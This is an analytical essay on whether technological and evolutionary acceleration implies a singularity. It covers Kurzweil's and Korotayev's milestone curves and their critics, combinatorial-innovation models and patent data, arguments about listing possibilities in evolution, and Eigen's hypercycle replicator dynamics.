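Ray Kurzweil gave the idea its best-known name, the law of accelerating returns, in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. To show how each stage speeds up the next, he told the online magazine Edge that stone tools and fire took tens of thousands of years to catch on, while the printing press took about a century. Engineers drew the first computers on paper, and computers now work out most of the details of their successors. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he wrote that "innovation is multiplicative, not additive" and applied the law to both life-forms and technology. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he complained that people have always expected the future to be much like the present.

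He also quantified the law in Edge's *The Singularity*, claiming that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the current rate. The arithmetic is roughly right. Smooth doubling gives about 14,800 years, and counting each decade at its final rate gives about 20,000. But this growth is only exponential, so no year on the curve is mathematically different from the others.

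His date for the singularity must therefore come from somewhere else. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects that by 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument for that year and finds that it rests largely on the falling price of computation and a guess at how much computation it would take to transform society.

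Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, includes events from the history of life in a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the time by a fixed factor. The events fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present. Kurzweil's notes to the chart, *Countdown to Singularity*, cite geological papers on the earliest traces of life, but Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found the source of the list too obscure to reconstruct. He instead analysed another of Kurzweil's charts, for which the dates were available.

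### From gaps to a curve

Those dates came from Theodore Modis, a forecaster in Geneva, who published a list of 27 "canonical milestones" in 2002 and 2003. The list begins with the origin of the Milky Way, 10 billion years ago, and ends with the internet and the human genome, dated to 1995. At almost the same time, the physicist Alexander Panov, in Moscow, compiled 20 "phase transitions" of the biosphere, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991.

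To turn such a list into a rate, divide one by each gap. Modis dates the Industrial Revolution to 225 years before 2000 and the next milestone (modern physics, electricity, the car and the aeroplane) to 100 years before. The gap is 125 years, so the rate is 1/125, or 0.008 milestones a year. Panov introduced this step, and Korotayev applied it to both lists. He then looked for the curve, and the end date, that fitted the rates best:

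Modis's list: rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Panov's list: rate = 1.886 / (2027 − t)

where t is the year. (The fitted powers of the remaining time were 1.003 and 1.01, close enough to 1 to leave out.) Two billion years before the end date, the first formula gives about one milestone every billion years. Two thousand years before, it gives one every thousand years, and two hundred years before, one a century. The feedback exponent of the rate is 2, as it was for population, and Korotayev shows that an exponential fits the same points badly. He is rather amused that Kurzweil, who calls the trend exponential, printed a textbook hyperbola a few pages after his countdown chart and did not notice the resemblance.

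The table compares some of Modis's gaps with those on the fitted curve.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Gap to the next | Gap on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 10 billion | 6 billion | 4.9 billion |
| Flowering plants | 139 million | 84 million | 68 million |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 1.1 million |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,100 | 5,400 |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 | 124 |
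| DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 38 |

Korotayev reports that each curve accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rate, and he was astonished by how close the fit was. The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the gaps between Modis's milestones range from 45 years to six billion years, and over so wide a range an error of a fifth barely lowers the percentage. The gaps typically differ from the curve by about that much, and one differs by half.

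The shape of the curve is also easy to produce. If each event in a list lies half as far from some end date as the event before it, each gap is half the remaining time, and the rate is exactly 2 divided by the remaining time. A numerator near 2 therefore reflects how finely the compiler divided the past. Picking twice as many milestones, with each gap still a fixed fraction of the remaining time, would give a larger numerator but the same hyperbolic shape.

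### Why the date falls near the present

People space out the past like this for reasons that have nothing to do with evolution. They know more about recent events and can tell them apart. Modis gives five entries to the last 600 years, but a single entry covers the Cambrian explosion, the first trees and the first insects, amphibians and reptiles. He dates that entry to 430 million years ago, while Panov puts the Cambrian explosion alone at 510 to 590 million. They even disagree about the asteroid that ended the dinosaurs, which Modis dates to 54.6 million years ago and Panov to 66 million. (An asteroid is an odd item anyway in a series that is supposed to accelerate itself, since it would have struck on the same day however fast life was evolving.)

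Combining events into single entries also keeps the recent part of the curve smooth. One of Modis's entries combines the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik. If he had listed DNA (1953) and Sputnik (1957) separately, with nothing between them, the gap would have been four years and the rate about nine times the curve's value.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes the objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. He argues that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn Kurzweil's countdown chart in 1800, it would have shown a singularity in 1800, and that a chart drawn when radio was invented or the first cities were founded would have shown one at that time. Kelly borrowed part of this argument from the blogger Kevin Drum, who noted in Washington Monthly that the chart stops about thirty years before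 the book appeared. Drum extended the line to the previous month and found that world-changing inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart.

Drum gets his result because the chart measures time back from the present, so the line has to reach a gap of zero at the present, whenever that is. Korotayev's version avoids this by measuring time to a fitted date. If that date is 2029, the expected gap in 2005 is about twelve years, which is not absurd. Kelly also assumes exponential growth. His claim that every point on the curve looks alike doesn't hold for a hyperbola, which has one date that stays the same as the observer moves along the curve.

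Franklin is harder to dismiss, because he would have drawn up a different list. With the numerator fixed at 2.054, each of Modis's gaps gives its own end date, which is the year the gap began plus 2.054 times its length. The gap between Greek democracy and the fall of Rome gives 1611, and the next, from the fall of Rome to the Renaissance, gives 2411. Only the three gaps since the Industrial Revolution agree to within a few decades, at 2032, 2003 and 2042. So the apparent precision of 2029 depends on which modern events seemed important to someone writing in about 2000. Franklin would presumably have found more milestones in the two centuries before 1800 than Modis did, and his last gaps would have been shorter.

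The calculated dates of the singularity tend to fall close to the year of the calculation. Panov first presented his analysis in November 2003 and placed the singularity in 2004. Korotayev used the same list with a different method and got 2027 in an article published in 2018. He also mentions Sergey Grinchenko, who arrived at 1981 in a 2001 paper.

### Two lists with few events in common

Korotayev at first had serious doubts about the selection, description and dating of the milestones, and says that most historians would share these doubts. The agreement between Modis's and Panov's lists changed his mind. Both told him that they had worked without knowing of each other, and they had no source in common. Modis used only Western works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were Russian works and another nine were translations into Russian. Only the origin of life has more or less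 the same name and date on both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match. Yet the two lists produce nearly identical curves. Korotayev concludes that there is a real regularity in the evolution of complexity on Earth.

This is the best argument for the curve, but I don't think separate sources are enough to establish it, because compilers who use different sources can still select events in the same way. Both men compiled their lists at the start of this century, from books that describe recent periods in more detail than remote ones. And if history had twenty-odd decisive turning points, two careful compilers should have found mostly the same ones. Korotayev could reply that events really have become more frequent, so any fair sample of them would follow the same curve. That is true, but we would also expect the two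 lists to produce similar curves if both compilers favored recent periods.

New events would be a better test if somebody fixed in advance what counts as a milestone. After the milestone that Modis dates to 1995, the first formula predicts more in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and the middle of 2026, each supposedly comparable with the Industrial Revolution. Candidates are easy to name, several of them from artificial intelligence, but without a rule nobody can say whether they qualify, or whether a period without candidates would have counted against the formula.

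Korotayev also draws support from the hyperbolic curve for world population, which has almost the same end date. Bellina and colleagues call it a mistake to treat population growth and the milestones as one process. Population grew hyperbolically, but for milestones only the *rate* does, and their total number rises much more slowly, with the logarithm of the remaining time. Korotayev draws this distinction too, but cites calculations by Alexey Fomin that seem to connect the two processes. Between successive transitions on Panov's list, human population grew by a factor of about 2.8, while the time between transitions shrank by a similar factor.

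This would follow from the shared date alone. If each transition is 1/2.7 times as far from 2027 as the one before, a population proportional to 1/(2027 − t) must be 2.7 times as large at each transition as at the previous one. The agreement between the dates still needs explaining, but it is weaker than it looks, because population before 1700 followed a flatter curve that, in Yakovenko's fit, diverges in 3130.

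### Runaway, slowdown or more of the same

Even if the acceleration is real, the curve alone does not show what will happen at its end. Kurzweil expects technical progress to keep speeding up until it changes human life beyond recognition. Korotayev sees no reason to expect the pace to rise by several orders of magnitude around 2029, although the formula requires it. He interprets the date as a sign of an inflection point, at which acceleration gives way to a long slowdown. He compares this with population growth, which stopped following its hyperbolic curve decades before the calculated date. He dates the turn in both population and world output to 1973, and believes that planetary-scale evolution has also begun to slow.

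LePoire, in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, shares this reading and emphasizes that progress would continue, only at a less stressful pace. Individual technologies often speed up and then mature, and he finds the same pattern in fundamental physics since the late sixteenth century. Each topic follows an S-shaped logistic curve, and so does the series as a whole. Discovery was slowest in the age of Galileo and Newton and fastest in the early to mid-twentieth century, with relativity, quantum mechanics and nuclear physics. In an earlier paper that Korotayev quotes, LePoire notes that half the discoveries are still to come at the inflection point of such a curve.

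LePoire also considers how the environment can slow development, which the lists leave out. He attributes the slowdown to more expensive energy, limited resources, harder problems in physics and the cost of looking after the environment. On this account, the hyperbolic trend continues only while the fuel lasts. He asks how close a civilisation would come to the singularity date on a planet where oil had never formed.

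Modis, who compiled the list behind one of Kurzweil's charts, draws a similar conclusion from his own milestones. Korotayev reports that Modis believes complexity was growing fastest around 2000 and will now grow more and more slowly. On a logistic curve, the gaps between milestones lengthen after the midpoint much as they shortened before it, so he expects milestones to become rarer. However, a single logistic curve plotted against time can't reproduce the whole history, because its early part is roughly exponential and the milestones accelerate faster than that. Reproducing the history would take a succession of such curves, each starting before the last has flattened.

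The milestone lists alone are not enough to distinguish runaway acceleration from a slowdown. The last three gaps in Modis's list are 125, 50 and 45 years, and the curve predicts 38 years for the last one. The difference is at most a hint of slowing and is well within the usual error. The case for an inflection rests on population, output and physics, where measurements after 1995 are possible.

Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, avoids the problem of choosing events by measuring energy flow per gram. He estimates about 40,000 ergs per second per gram for hunter-gatherers, 100,000 for early farmers and 500,000 for the average person today. Energy flow per gram has risen even faster in machines, but he finds "no evidence for an event of singular import or uniqueness" in these figures. He thinks the long rise is probably a sum of many S-curves, and those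 for engines and aircraft already seem to be levelling off.

Chaisson's measure can't rule out a break caused by superintelligence, though. A modern military jet scores more than 300 times as high as a laptop, and Chaisson says that the measure concerns complexity rather than intelligence. If a computer program became far more intelligent while running on the same machine, the machine's energy flow might not change.

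### Whether a continuation can be a singularity

Chaisson accepts the word "singularity" but uses it in the plural, counting the origin of life, the first many-celled organisms and the birth of language as earlier singularities. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, also sees the singularity as continuing an acceleration that began with life, driven by the reuse of existing parts at higher levels. He defines it as a period in which major breakthroughs come so quickly that the human condition changes within a lifetime. He leaves open whether progress later levels off, and treats the infinity as an idealisation that marks a threshold, as in a phase transition.

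That comparison helps show how a change can be both continuous and abrupt. The temperature of heated water rises smoothly, but at 100°C the water boils. When Kelly republished his essay in 2026, a reader of his newsletter made much the same point: a smooth curve of rates is not evidence against a sudden change in how things are organised. Apparently Kelly himself replied, conceding the point and admitting that he had confused such a transition with an intelligence explosion. He had already suggested in the original essay that people inside a transition might not notice it. The first speakers of a language, for example, presumably didn't notice a sudden change.

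Continuity is therefore compatible with some senses of "singularity". A hyperbola follows a single law right up to the date of its singularity, so the mathematical sense needs no break. Vinge's sense can be compatible too, because a curve of rates gives only the timing of the next milestone. Someone who had plotted everything up to the invention of agriculture would have had no idea that writing was coming. But continuity rules out a singularity in the sense of a break in the trend. If the next milestone arrives on the schedule set by the previous ones, it belongs to a steep stretch of the old curve, however much it changes people's lives. Of the readings compared here, only Korotayev's clearly includes a break in the rate, with the acceleration ending and a slower law of growth taking over.

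## Inventions built from earlier inventions

The milestone lists show an acceleration but not its cause. One possible cause is that people build new things out of old ones. A light bulb combines electric current, a heated filament, an inert gas and a glass bulb, and nobody could have made one before all four existed. Every new invention can become part of later ones, so the number of combinations to try grows much faster than the number of things already made. Several researchers have turned this idea into equations, some of which have a finite-time singularity.

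### The adjacent possible and its equation

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) includes ideas, words, molecules and machines that could be produced by slightly changing or recombining existing material. In *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009), Kauffman's example is the swim bladder, the gas-filled sac that helps many fish stay at a given depth. It was in the adjacent possible once lungfish existed, but not while all life was single-celled. Each step in evolution or invention makes further things possible, so the adjacent possible grows.

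The length of a "step" varies. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) places the Space Shuttle in the adjacent possible of the early twentieth century, when Robert Goddard was trying to build rockets, although many other inventions had to come first. Kauffman's equation requires a stricter rule, under which any combination of existing items is one step. According to *Biocosmology* (2022), he proposed the underlying theory as a substitute for the complete space of possible states that physicists usually start with.

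The equation is

M′ = (1 − μ)·M + α₂·(number of pairs) + α₃·(number of triples) + …

where M is the number of items now, M′ is the number one period later, μ is the share of items lost in each period, and each α is the share of combinations of that size that succeed. The sum continues up to the single combination that uses every item. The shares usually fall as combinations get larger, because many parts are harder to fit together than two.

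*The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) starts with the extreme case in which every combination succeeds and nothing is lost. If there are M items, each is either in a selection or out of it, which gives 2^M selections. Removing the empty selection and the M single items leaves 2^M − M − 1 combinations. Two items, A and B, have one combination, AB, which brings the total to three items. Those three have three pairs and one triple, which brings the total to seven, and those seven have 120 combinations, which brings it to 127.

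| Period | Items | Combinations available | Items if no combination counts twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 120 | 6 |
| 3 | 127 | about 10^38 | 59 |
| 4 | about 10^38 | – | about 6 × 10^17 |

The equation wrongly adds AB again in every later period. The last column corrects this, but the correction makes little difference overall.

Lower success rates delay rapid growth but don't prevent it. If only 1% of combinations succeed, two items take 85 periods to grow past ten billion, and the number barely increases for most of that time. If instead one pair in a thousand succeeds, and each additional part makes success another thousand times less likely, the wait is 1,392 periods.

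The feedback exponent depends on how many parts can go into one combination. There are roughly M²/2 pairs, so if only pairs succeed, the exponent is 2, as in Kremer's model of population. If combinations of up to four parts succeed, the exponent is 4. With no limit on the number of parts, growth eventually outpaces every power of M.

### From steps to continuous time

Cortês and colleagues give a short argument that the continuous version reaches infinity. Adding one item at least doubles the number of available combinations, because every old combination can occur with or without the new item, so each item takes at most half as long to arrive as the one before. If the first takes T years, all the others together take at most T/2 + T/4 + T/8 and so on, which adds up to T, so the number of items becomes infinite within 2T years.

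Bellina and colleagues derive the date exactly. When M is not too small, 2^M is close enough to the number of combinations, and the equation becomes

dM/dt = r·2^M

where r is the share of combinations that succeed per year. Adding up the time needed for each small gain, from the starting number M₀ to infinity, gives

T = 1 / (r·ln 2·2^M₀)

Suppose there are ten items and one combination in 100,000 produces a new item each year. The number of items then becomes infinite after 141 years. The eleventh item takes 70 years to appear and the twelfth takes another 35. Once there are twenty items, the number becomes infinite within 50 days.

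The number of items approaches infinity unusually slowly, because each halving of the remaining time adds only one. One second before the end, there are still only 42. Von Foerster's population curve, by contrast, reaches absurdly large values years before the date when it becomes infinite. The model evidently leaves out the time it takes to make things, since it goes from 42 inventions to infinitely many in the last second.

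Bellina and colleagues object more generally that real systems are discrete and finite. A model that advances in steps, they argue, never reaches infinity, because each step adds a finite number of combinations to a finite number of items. Cortês and colleagues agree about the mathematics, but consider the missing infinity "an artefact of the discretisation".

Counting only whole items does not by itself remove the infinity. Steel and colleagues let items appear one at a time at random moments and proved that, if no items are lost, their number becomes infinite in finite time with probability 1. The fixed period removes the infinity, because something made in one period cannot be used as a part until the next. This is a delay of the kind Ord considered, and it is realistic if inventors need some minimum time to hear of a new part and build with it. Growth still accelerates with this delay,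 which the table above already includes. The number of items there goes from 2 to about 10^38 in four periods.

One of Bellina and colleagues' own discrete calculations still leads to a singularity. They fit a singularity in about 2058 to Modis's milestones, then use a discrete version of the model to forecast the next two milestones for 2045 and 2065. Since 2065 is after the supposed singularity, they conclude that the concept does not apply to the discrete model. But each step in this version lasts only until the next milestone, so the steps get shorter too. Each gap is about two-thirds as long as the one before (30 years, 20, 13 and so on), so infinitely many of them fit in before a singularity in about 2103, 45 years later than the original one.

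### Lost items and missing inventors

Inventions also disappear, as most harness shops did after the car arrived. In the equation, losses rise in proportion to the number of items, while combinations rise far faster. A given rate of loss therefore either destroys the collection early or has little effect. For two items and a 1% success rate, the threshold is a loss of 0.5% per period. At 0.4999%, the explosion comes after 686 periods instead of 85, and at 1% every item disappears. Steel and colleagues ran ten random simulations, each starting with ten items. Seven collections exploded and three died out. They also proved that no collection can stay at a steady size forever.

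The number of trials is a more serious limit. For a fixed share of all combinations to succeed in each period, people must try them or at least rule them out, and 42 items already have more than four trillion combinations. In *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016) cite the economist Martin Weitzman's view that our ability to turn abundant ideas into usable form may limit growth. Cortês and colleagues also mention a version of the equation in which the number of inventors limits invention, but they leave it for future work.

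If each inventor can test only a certain number of combinations a year, the flow of inventions probably depends mainly on the number of inventors, as Kremer assumed. The vast number of possible combinations then ensures only that inventors never run out of things to try.

### How fast old inventions go out of use

Solé and colleagues change the equation in a different way, by including how many earlier inventions a new one needs and how quickly old inventions stop being useful as parts. Growth can then be either explosive or ordinary, with a sharp boundary between the two.

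The calculation has three steps. First, number all inventions in the order in which they appeared. An invention followed by n later ones gets the weight n^(−γ), where γ sets the speed of ageing. With γ = 0, age makes no difference. With γ = 0.5, an invention with a hundred successors counts for a tenth as much as one with a single successor. Next, add up the weights of all N inventions, which gives a usable stock proportional to N^(1−γ). Finally, suppose that each new invention needs k parts from this stock. The rate of invention is then proportional to the stock multiplied by itself k times:

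dN/dt = c·N^(k·(1−γ))

where c is a constant. The feedback exponent is k·(1 − γ), and there is a finite-time singularity if this is above 1, or in other words if k is greater than 1/(1 − γ).

| Parts needed (k) | No ageing (γ = 0) | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.2 |

The case with two parts and γ = 0.5 lies on the boundary. At that rate of ageing, a million inventions count as much as 2,000 new ones. Because each invention combines two parts, the rate of invention depends on the square of 2,000, which is four million, or four times the total number of inventions. The same factor of four applies to any other total, so the rate of invention is proportional to the number of inventions, and that number grows at an ordinary exponential rate.

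This kind of ageing never makes an old invention completely useless. Solé and colleagues also examine a version in which the weights fall exponentially. The usable stock then has a ceiling, which is half a million inventions in their illustrative example. Once the stock is close to the ceiling, inventors have the same amount of material to work with every year, and the total number of inventions grows linearly, however many parts each one needs. Solé and colleagues call the obsolete inventions a "black hole", which expands behind the usable ones. The curve is still hyperbolic in its early years, though, so early data would again point to a singularity that never comes.

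All this depends on measuring age by the number of later inventions. When invention speeds up, parts become obsolete sooner in calendar time, so obsolescence always speeds up just as fast. If parts instead went out of use at a fixed rate per year, obsolescence would not speed up with invention. For inventions made from pairs, additions to the usable stock would then be proportional to the square of its size, while losses would be proportional only to its size, so a large enough stock would still explode.

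Measuring a part's age by the number of later inventions seems more natural, since people usually abandon a part because something better has replaced it. But screws and wheels are still used after millions of later inventions. Ageing therefore slows combinatorial growth, though whether it rules out a singularity depends on how many parts stay in use as long as the screw has.

### Two centuries of American patents

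Patent records let researchers count inventions and their parts separately. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014), Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues used all American patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners give each patent one or more codes for the technologies that make it new. There are about 161,000 codes. Code 505/160, for example, covers measuring and testing with superconductors above 30 kelvin. Youn and colleagues treated the codes as parts and the patents as combinations of them.

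Until about 1870, patents, codes and distinct combinations of codes all grew exponentially. New codes then became much rarer, while patents and combinations kept growing together. Bellina and colleagues describe the growth of codes as linear up to 1980. Throughout the two centuries, about 60% of new patents used a new combination, and the rest reused an old one. Inventors were not running out of combinations, because those in use are a tiny fraction of what the existing codes would allow.

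American invention therefore looks combinatorial but not explosive. Its exponential growth implies a feedback exponent of about 1, well below the value of 2 that unrestricted pairing would give. In the model of Solé and colleagues, this requires ageing that cancels the effect of having several parts. Youn and colleagues report a sign of ageing, since older codes have not accumulated noticeably more uses than younger ones despite having had more time. But patents have also become more complex. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents have a single code, compared with about 12% now. More parts should raise the exponent, so either ageing has become faster to compensate or something else, such as the supply of inventors, determines how fast invention grows.

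Bellina and colleagues explain the same data without ageing. In their model, the number of patents per new code grows exponentially with the number of codes. Since the number of codes grows linearly with time, the number of patents grows exponentially and there is no singularity. At the 2020 total of 160,586 codes, their fitted curve gives about 821 patents for each new code.

The patent model fits well, but it takes the slow growth of codes from the data and doesn't explain it. Kauffman's equation produces explosive growth because successful combinations become parts of new ones. In the patent model they don't, because patents and codes are different kinds of things. The model therefore leaves out the loop that would produce a singularity, so the absence of a singularity in the model does little to explain why the loop is weak in practice.

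Patent counts are also a poor measure of technical progress. A patent on recombinant DNA counts the same as one on a slightly better toothbrush, and unpatented inventions don't count at all. Some of the growth before 1870 came from inventors who hurried to patent things that already existed. Over half of all American patents date from after 1980. Among patents with several codes, the share whose codes all fall within a single broad class of technology has grown since about 1970, from about 30% in the decades after the Second World War to about 50% now.

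When the Patent Office creates a code, it reclassifies every earlier patent that fits. The codes therefore date technologies in hindsight, and the newest technologies may not have codes yet, which would exaggerate any recent slowdown. The records are good evidence that combination alone need not produce runaway growth in the *number* of inventions, but they don't show whether important inventions have been coming faster.

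### Possibilities that nobody can list

All these models assume that possibilities can at least be counted. In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012), Kauffman himself and the mathematicians Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil argue that in evolution nobody can state the possibilities in advance. They first contrast evolution with physics. An astronomer who studies a planet decides beforehand which quantities matter, such as position and momentum. The orbit may be chaotic and impossible to predict, but it stays within the space of possibilities that the astronomer defined at the start.

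In evolution, the quantities that matter keep changing. An air-filled sac that helps a fish breathe may turn out to help it float, and selection can then act on buoyancy. Longo and colleagues hold that the possible uses of a body part have no definite number and no natural order, so no procedure could list them all. Which uses matter becomes clear only after selection has acted. Without a list of the relevant quantities, nobody can write a law of motion for evolution. In his 2009 paper, Kauffman adds that nobody can assign probabilities either, because the number of possibilities is unknown. He and his co-authors prefer to speak of "enablement". Swim bladders, for example, made it possible for a bacterium to evolve to live in them, but did not cause one to do so.

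The argument is hard to reconcile with Kauffman's equation, because if the number of possibilities is unknown, it can't be 2^M. The equation counts combinations of parts, but the argument is about uses, and a single part may have any number of uses. At most, the equation describes how fast novelty arrives, but it doesn't specify what that novelty will be.

*Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) shows that the strict version of the claim requires an infinite system. The paper treats a description as a way of grouping a system's detailed states that keeps only the differences that matter. A finite system has a finite number of possible groupings (115,975 for ten states). If the system is also deterministic, it must eventually repeat itself, so a long enough calculation would show which differences ever become relevant.

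This can fail for infinite systems. Palessandro constructs an infinite system in which every variable that could ever matter is listed from the start, but deciding whether a given variable will ever matter is equivalent to the halting problem. That is the problem of determining whether a given computer program will eventually stop, and no algorithm can solve it for every program.

Longo and colleagues might answer that evolution is not deterministic, since they trace some mutations to quantum events that have no cause. The dispute hardly matters for forecasting, because a forecaster needs a list of possibilities that someone can finish. Palessandro accepts that a finite system may be impossible to list in practice. Longo and colleagues estimate that making every possible protein of 200 amino acids would take 10^39 times the age of the universe, even if every particle in the universe did nothing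 else.

If this is right even in practice, it weakens the idea of a singularity as the point where prediction fails. Nobody observing single-celled life could have foreseen swim bladders, let alone the bacteria inside them. The opaque wall that Vinge saw across the future would always have been there, so its presence couldn't set one century apart from another.

One can reply that the limit of what we can foresee may be getting closer in time. Suppose a forecaster can always foresee the next new item but never the one after it. In the earlier example with a success rate of one in 100,000, the forecaster has 70 years to prepare when there are ten items, but only 25 days when there are twenty.

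The change might also come without warning. Cortês and colleagues describe a variant in which items mostly evolve singly, as dogs do, and only rarely by combination. In their example, the number of items grows by a steady 1% per period for about 210 periods, reaching roughly 17, and then explodes, with no sign of the coming change in the earlier exponential growth.

This reply measures the failure of prediction by the number of years over which forecasts remain useful. Patent records suggest that this number depends on what is being forecast. New kinds of part, as measured by patent codes, arrived at a roughly constant rate for about a century after 1870, so a forecaster who could foresee a fixed number of them would have seen roughly the same number of years ahead throughout. New combinations of parts arrived at an exponentially growing rate, so that forecaster's range for combinations would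 have halved each time the rate doubled, but it would never have reached zero.

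## Self-copying molecules that grow faster than exponentially

Evolutionary theory has contained a finite-time singularity since the 1970s, when the chemist Manfred Eigen and his collaborator Peter Schuster, studying how life could have begun, proposed that early molecules sped up one another's copying. They derived hyperbolic growth from this chemical mechanism, whereas von Foerster's group had inferred it from estimates of past populations. They also worked out what happens when several things that grow this way compete for the same materials.

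### The hypercycle

Eigen started with the problem of copying errors. The first replicating molecules were probably short chains of RNA, a relative of DNA, and had no enzymes to copy them accurately. If each base (one letter of the chain) has a 1% chance of being copied wrong, a chain of 100 bases comes out perfect 37% of the time, but a chain of 1,000 bases only about once in 23,000 attempts. Selection cannot preserve a sequence that copying errors destroy so quickly. *Hypercycle* (Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz, 2016) gives about 100 bases as the longest chain that could survive without enzymes, which is probably too short to encode the copying machinery that longer chains need.

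Eigen's solution was to divide the information among several short molecules. On their own, these would compete for the same building blocks until only the fastest copier remained. He therefore arranged them in a ring, which he called a hypercycle. Each molecule copies itself and also speeds up the copying of the next one, and the last speeds up the first. A molecule that drove out the others would lose the one that speeds up its own copying.

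For member i of the ring, the growth law is

dxᵢ/dt = k·xᵢ·xᵢ₋₁

where xᵢ is its concentration and xᵢ₋₁ that of the molecule before it. If all members are equally common, this becomes dx/dt = k·x², the growth equation with p = 2. The square arises because copying depends on two molecules meeting, and doubling every concentration makes the meetings four times as frequent. With perfect mixing and unlimited resources, the two conditions in *Nonequilibrium entropic bounds for Darwinian replicators* (2017), the concentration becomes infinite at t = 1/(k·x₀), where x₀ is its starting value.

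### Who wins under each growth law

The biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith described competing replicators with the family of growth laws dx/dt = k·x^p, as Karev and Koonin (2013) recount in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*. The feedback exponent p determines what kind of competitor wins, because growth per molecule is k·x^(p−1). If p is below 1, growth per molecule falls as a type becomes more common, so rare types catch up. If p equals 1, it doesn't depend on how common the type is. If p is above 1, it rises as a type becomes more common, so being common is itself an advantage.

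Suppose type A has k = 1 and starts with 10 molecules, while type B has k = 2 and starts with 4. Both types share a vessel whose outflow removes them in proportion to their numbers and keeps the total at 14.

| Exponent p | Growth per molecule of A | Growth per molecule of B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.32 | 1 | both persist, A at 20% and B at 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | B takes over |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | A takes over |

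Szathmáry calls the three outcomes "survival of everybody", "survival of the fittest" and "survival of the common". *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network* (Kamimura and Kaneko, 2017) calls the last one "survival of the first".

Without the outflow, A would become infinite at time 0.1 and B at 0.125. By time 0.09, A would already have 100 molecules and B about 14. With the outflow, both types initially lose molecules at a rate of 9.43 per molecule, so A grows at a net rate of 0.57 per molecule and B shrinks at 1.43. By time 0.43, A makes up 99% of the total, even though it is the less efficient type and the vessel never contains more than 14 molecules. Faster-than-exponential growth can therefore lock in one type's dominance without any quantity becoming infinite.

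The lead is also hard to reverse. *Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Approach to the Population Dynamics of Early Replicators* derives the share that a type needs to win. For A, that share is k_B/(k_A + k_B), or two-thirds, and A starts with 71%. Once A has taken over, a newcomer that makes up 1% of the molecules can replace it only if the newcomer is more than 99 times as efficient. Eigen and Schuster called this once-for-ever selection and thought it could explain why living things share one genetic code and build their molecules in only one of two possible mirror-image forms. Another possible explanation for the shared code is that once thousands of proteins depend on a code, almost any change to it spoils many of them at once.

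The head start a less efficient type needs depends on how far p is above 1. A's lead of 2.5 to 1 makes up for its lower efficiency only if p is greater than about 1.76. With p = 1.1, a type that is half as efficient needs 1,024 times as many molecules as its rival. So when p is only slightly above 1, a lead gives little protection against a more efficient rival, whether the leader is a type of molecule or an AI project.

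Hypercycles grow faster when they are common, which puts a new one at a disadvantage. *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (2025) notes that an established hypercycle outcompetes ordinary exponential replicators. But a rare one has almost no other molecules to help it copy, so its growth per molecule is close to zero. Rosas and Fontanari show in *Spatial Dynamics and the Evolution of Enzyme Production* (2003) that in a well-mixed solution, a rare hypercycle can't invade a population of ordinary replicators or of another hypercycle. *Field theory of molecular cooperators* (2015) adds that chance and the decay of molecules may cancel out its potential for rapid growth. The theory is much better at explaining how an established hypercycle would persist than how the first one arose.

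### Replicators in the laboratory

The first artificial replicators had an exponent below 1. In 1986 the chemist Günter von Kiedrowski reported a short DNA strand that copied itself without an enzyme. *Approaches to the Origin of Life on Earth* explains the design with the simplified sequence CCCGGG. C pairs with G, so the strand holds a loose GGG against its CCC end and a loose CCC against its GGG end. The two pieces then join to form a new strand with the same sequence.

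The new strand also sticks to the old one, and neither can be copied again until they separate. Pairs form at a rate proportional to the square of the number of single strands and break up at a rate proportional to the number of pairs. When the two rates balance, the number of pairs is proportional to the square of the number of single strands. At high concentrations almost every strand is in a pair, so the number free to act as templates is proportional to the square root of the total. Quadrupling the number of strands therefore only doubles the rate of copying, so the exponent is one half.

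Karev and Koonin report that almost all artificial replicators studied since then follow this law. Varga and Szathmáry proved that all competing types that follow it survive if the total concentration stays constant. Their final shares are proportional to k², which gives the 20% and 80% in the table. Meszéna and Szathmáry (2001), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators*, explain when this result fails. At low concentrations, strands rarely meet, so they don't slow the growth of their own type. If strands of different types can pair with each other, they also slow the growth of other types, and the fitter type may win.

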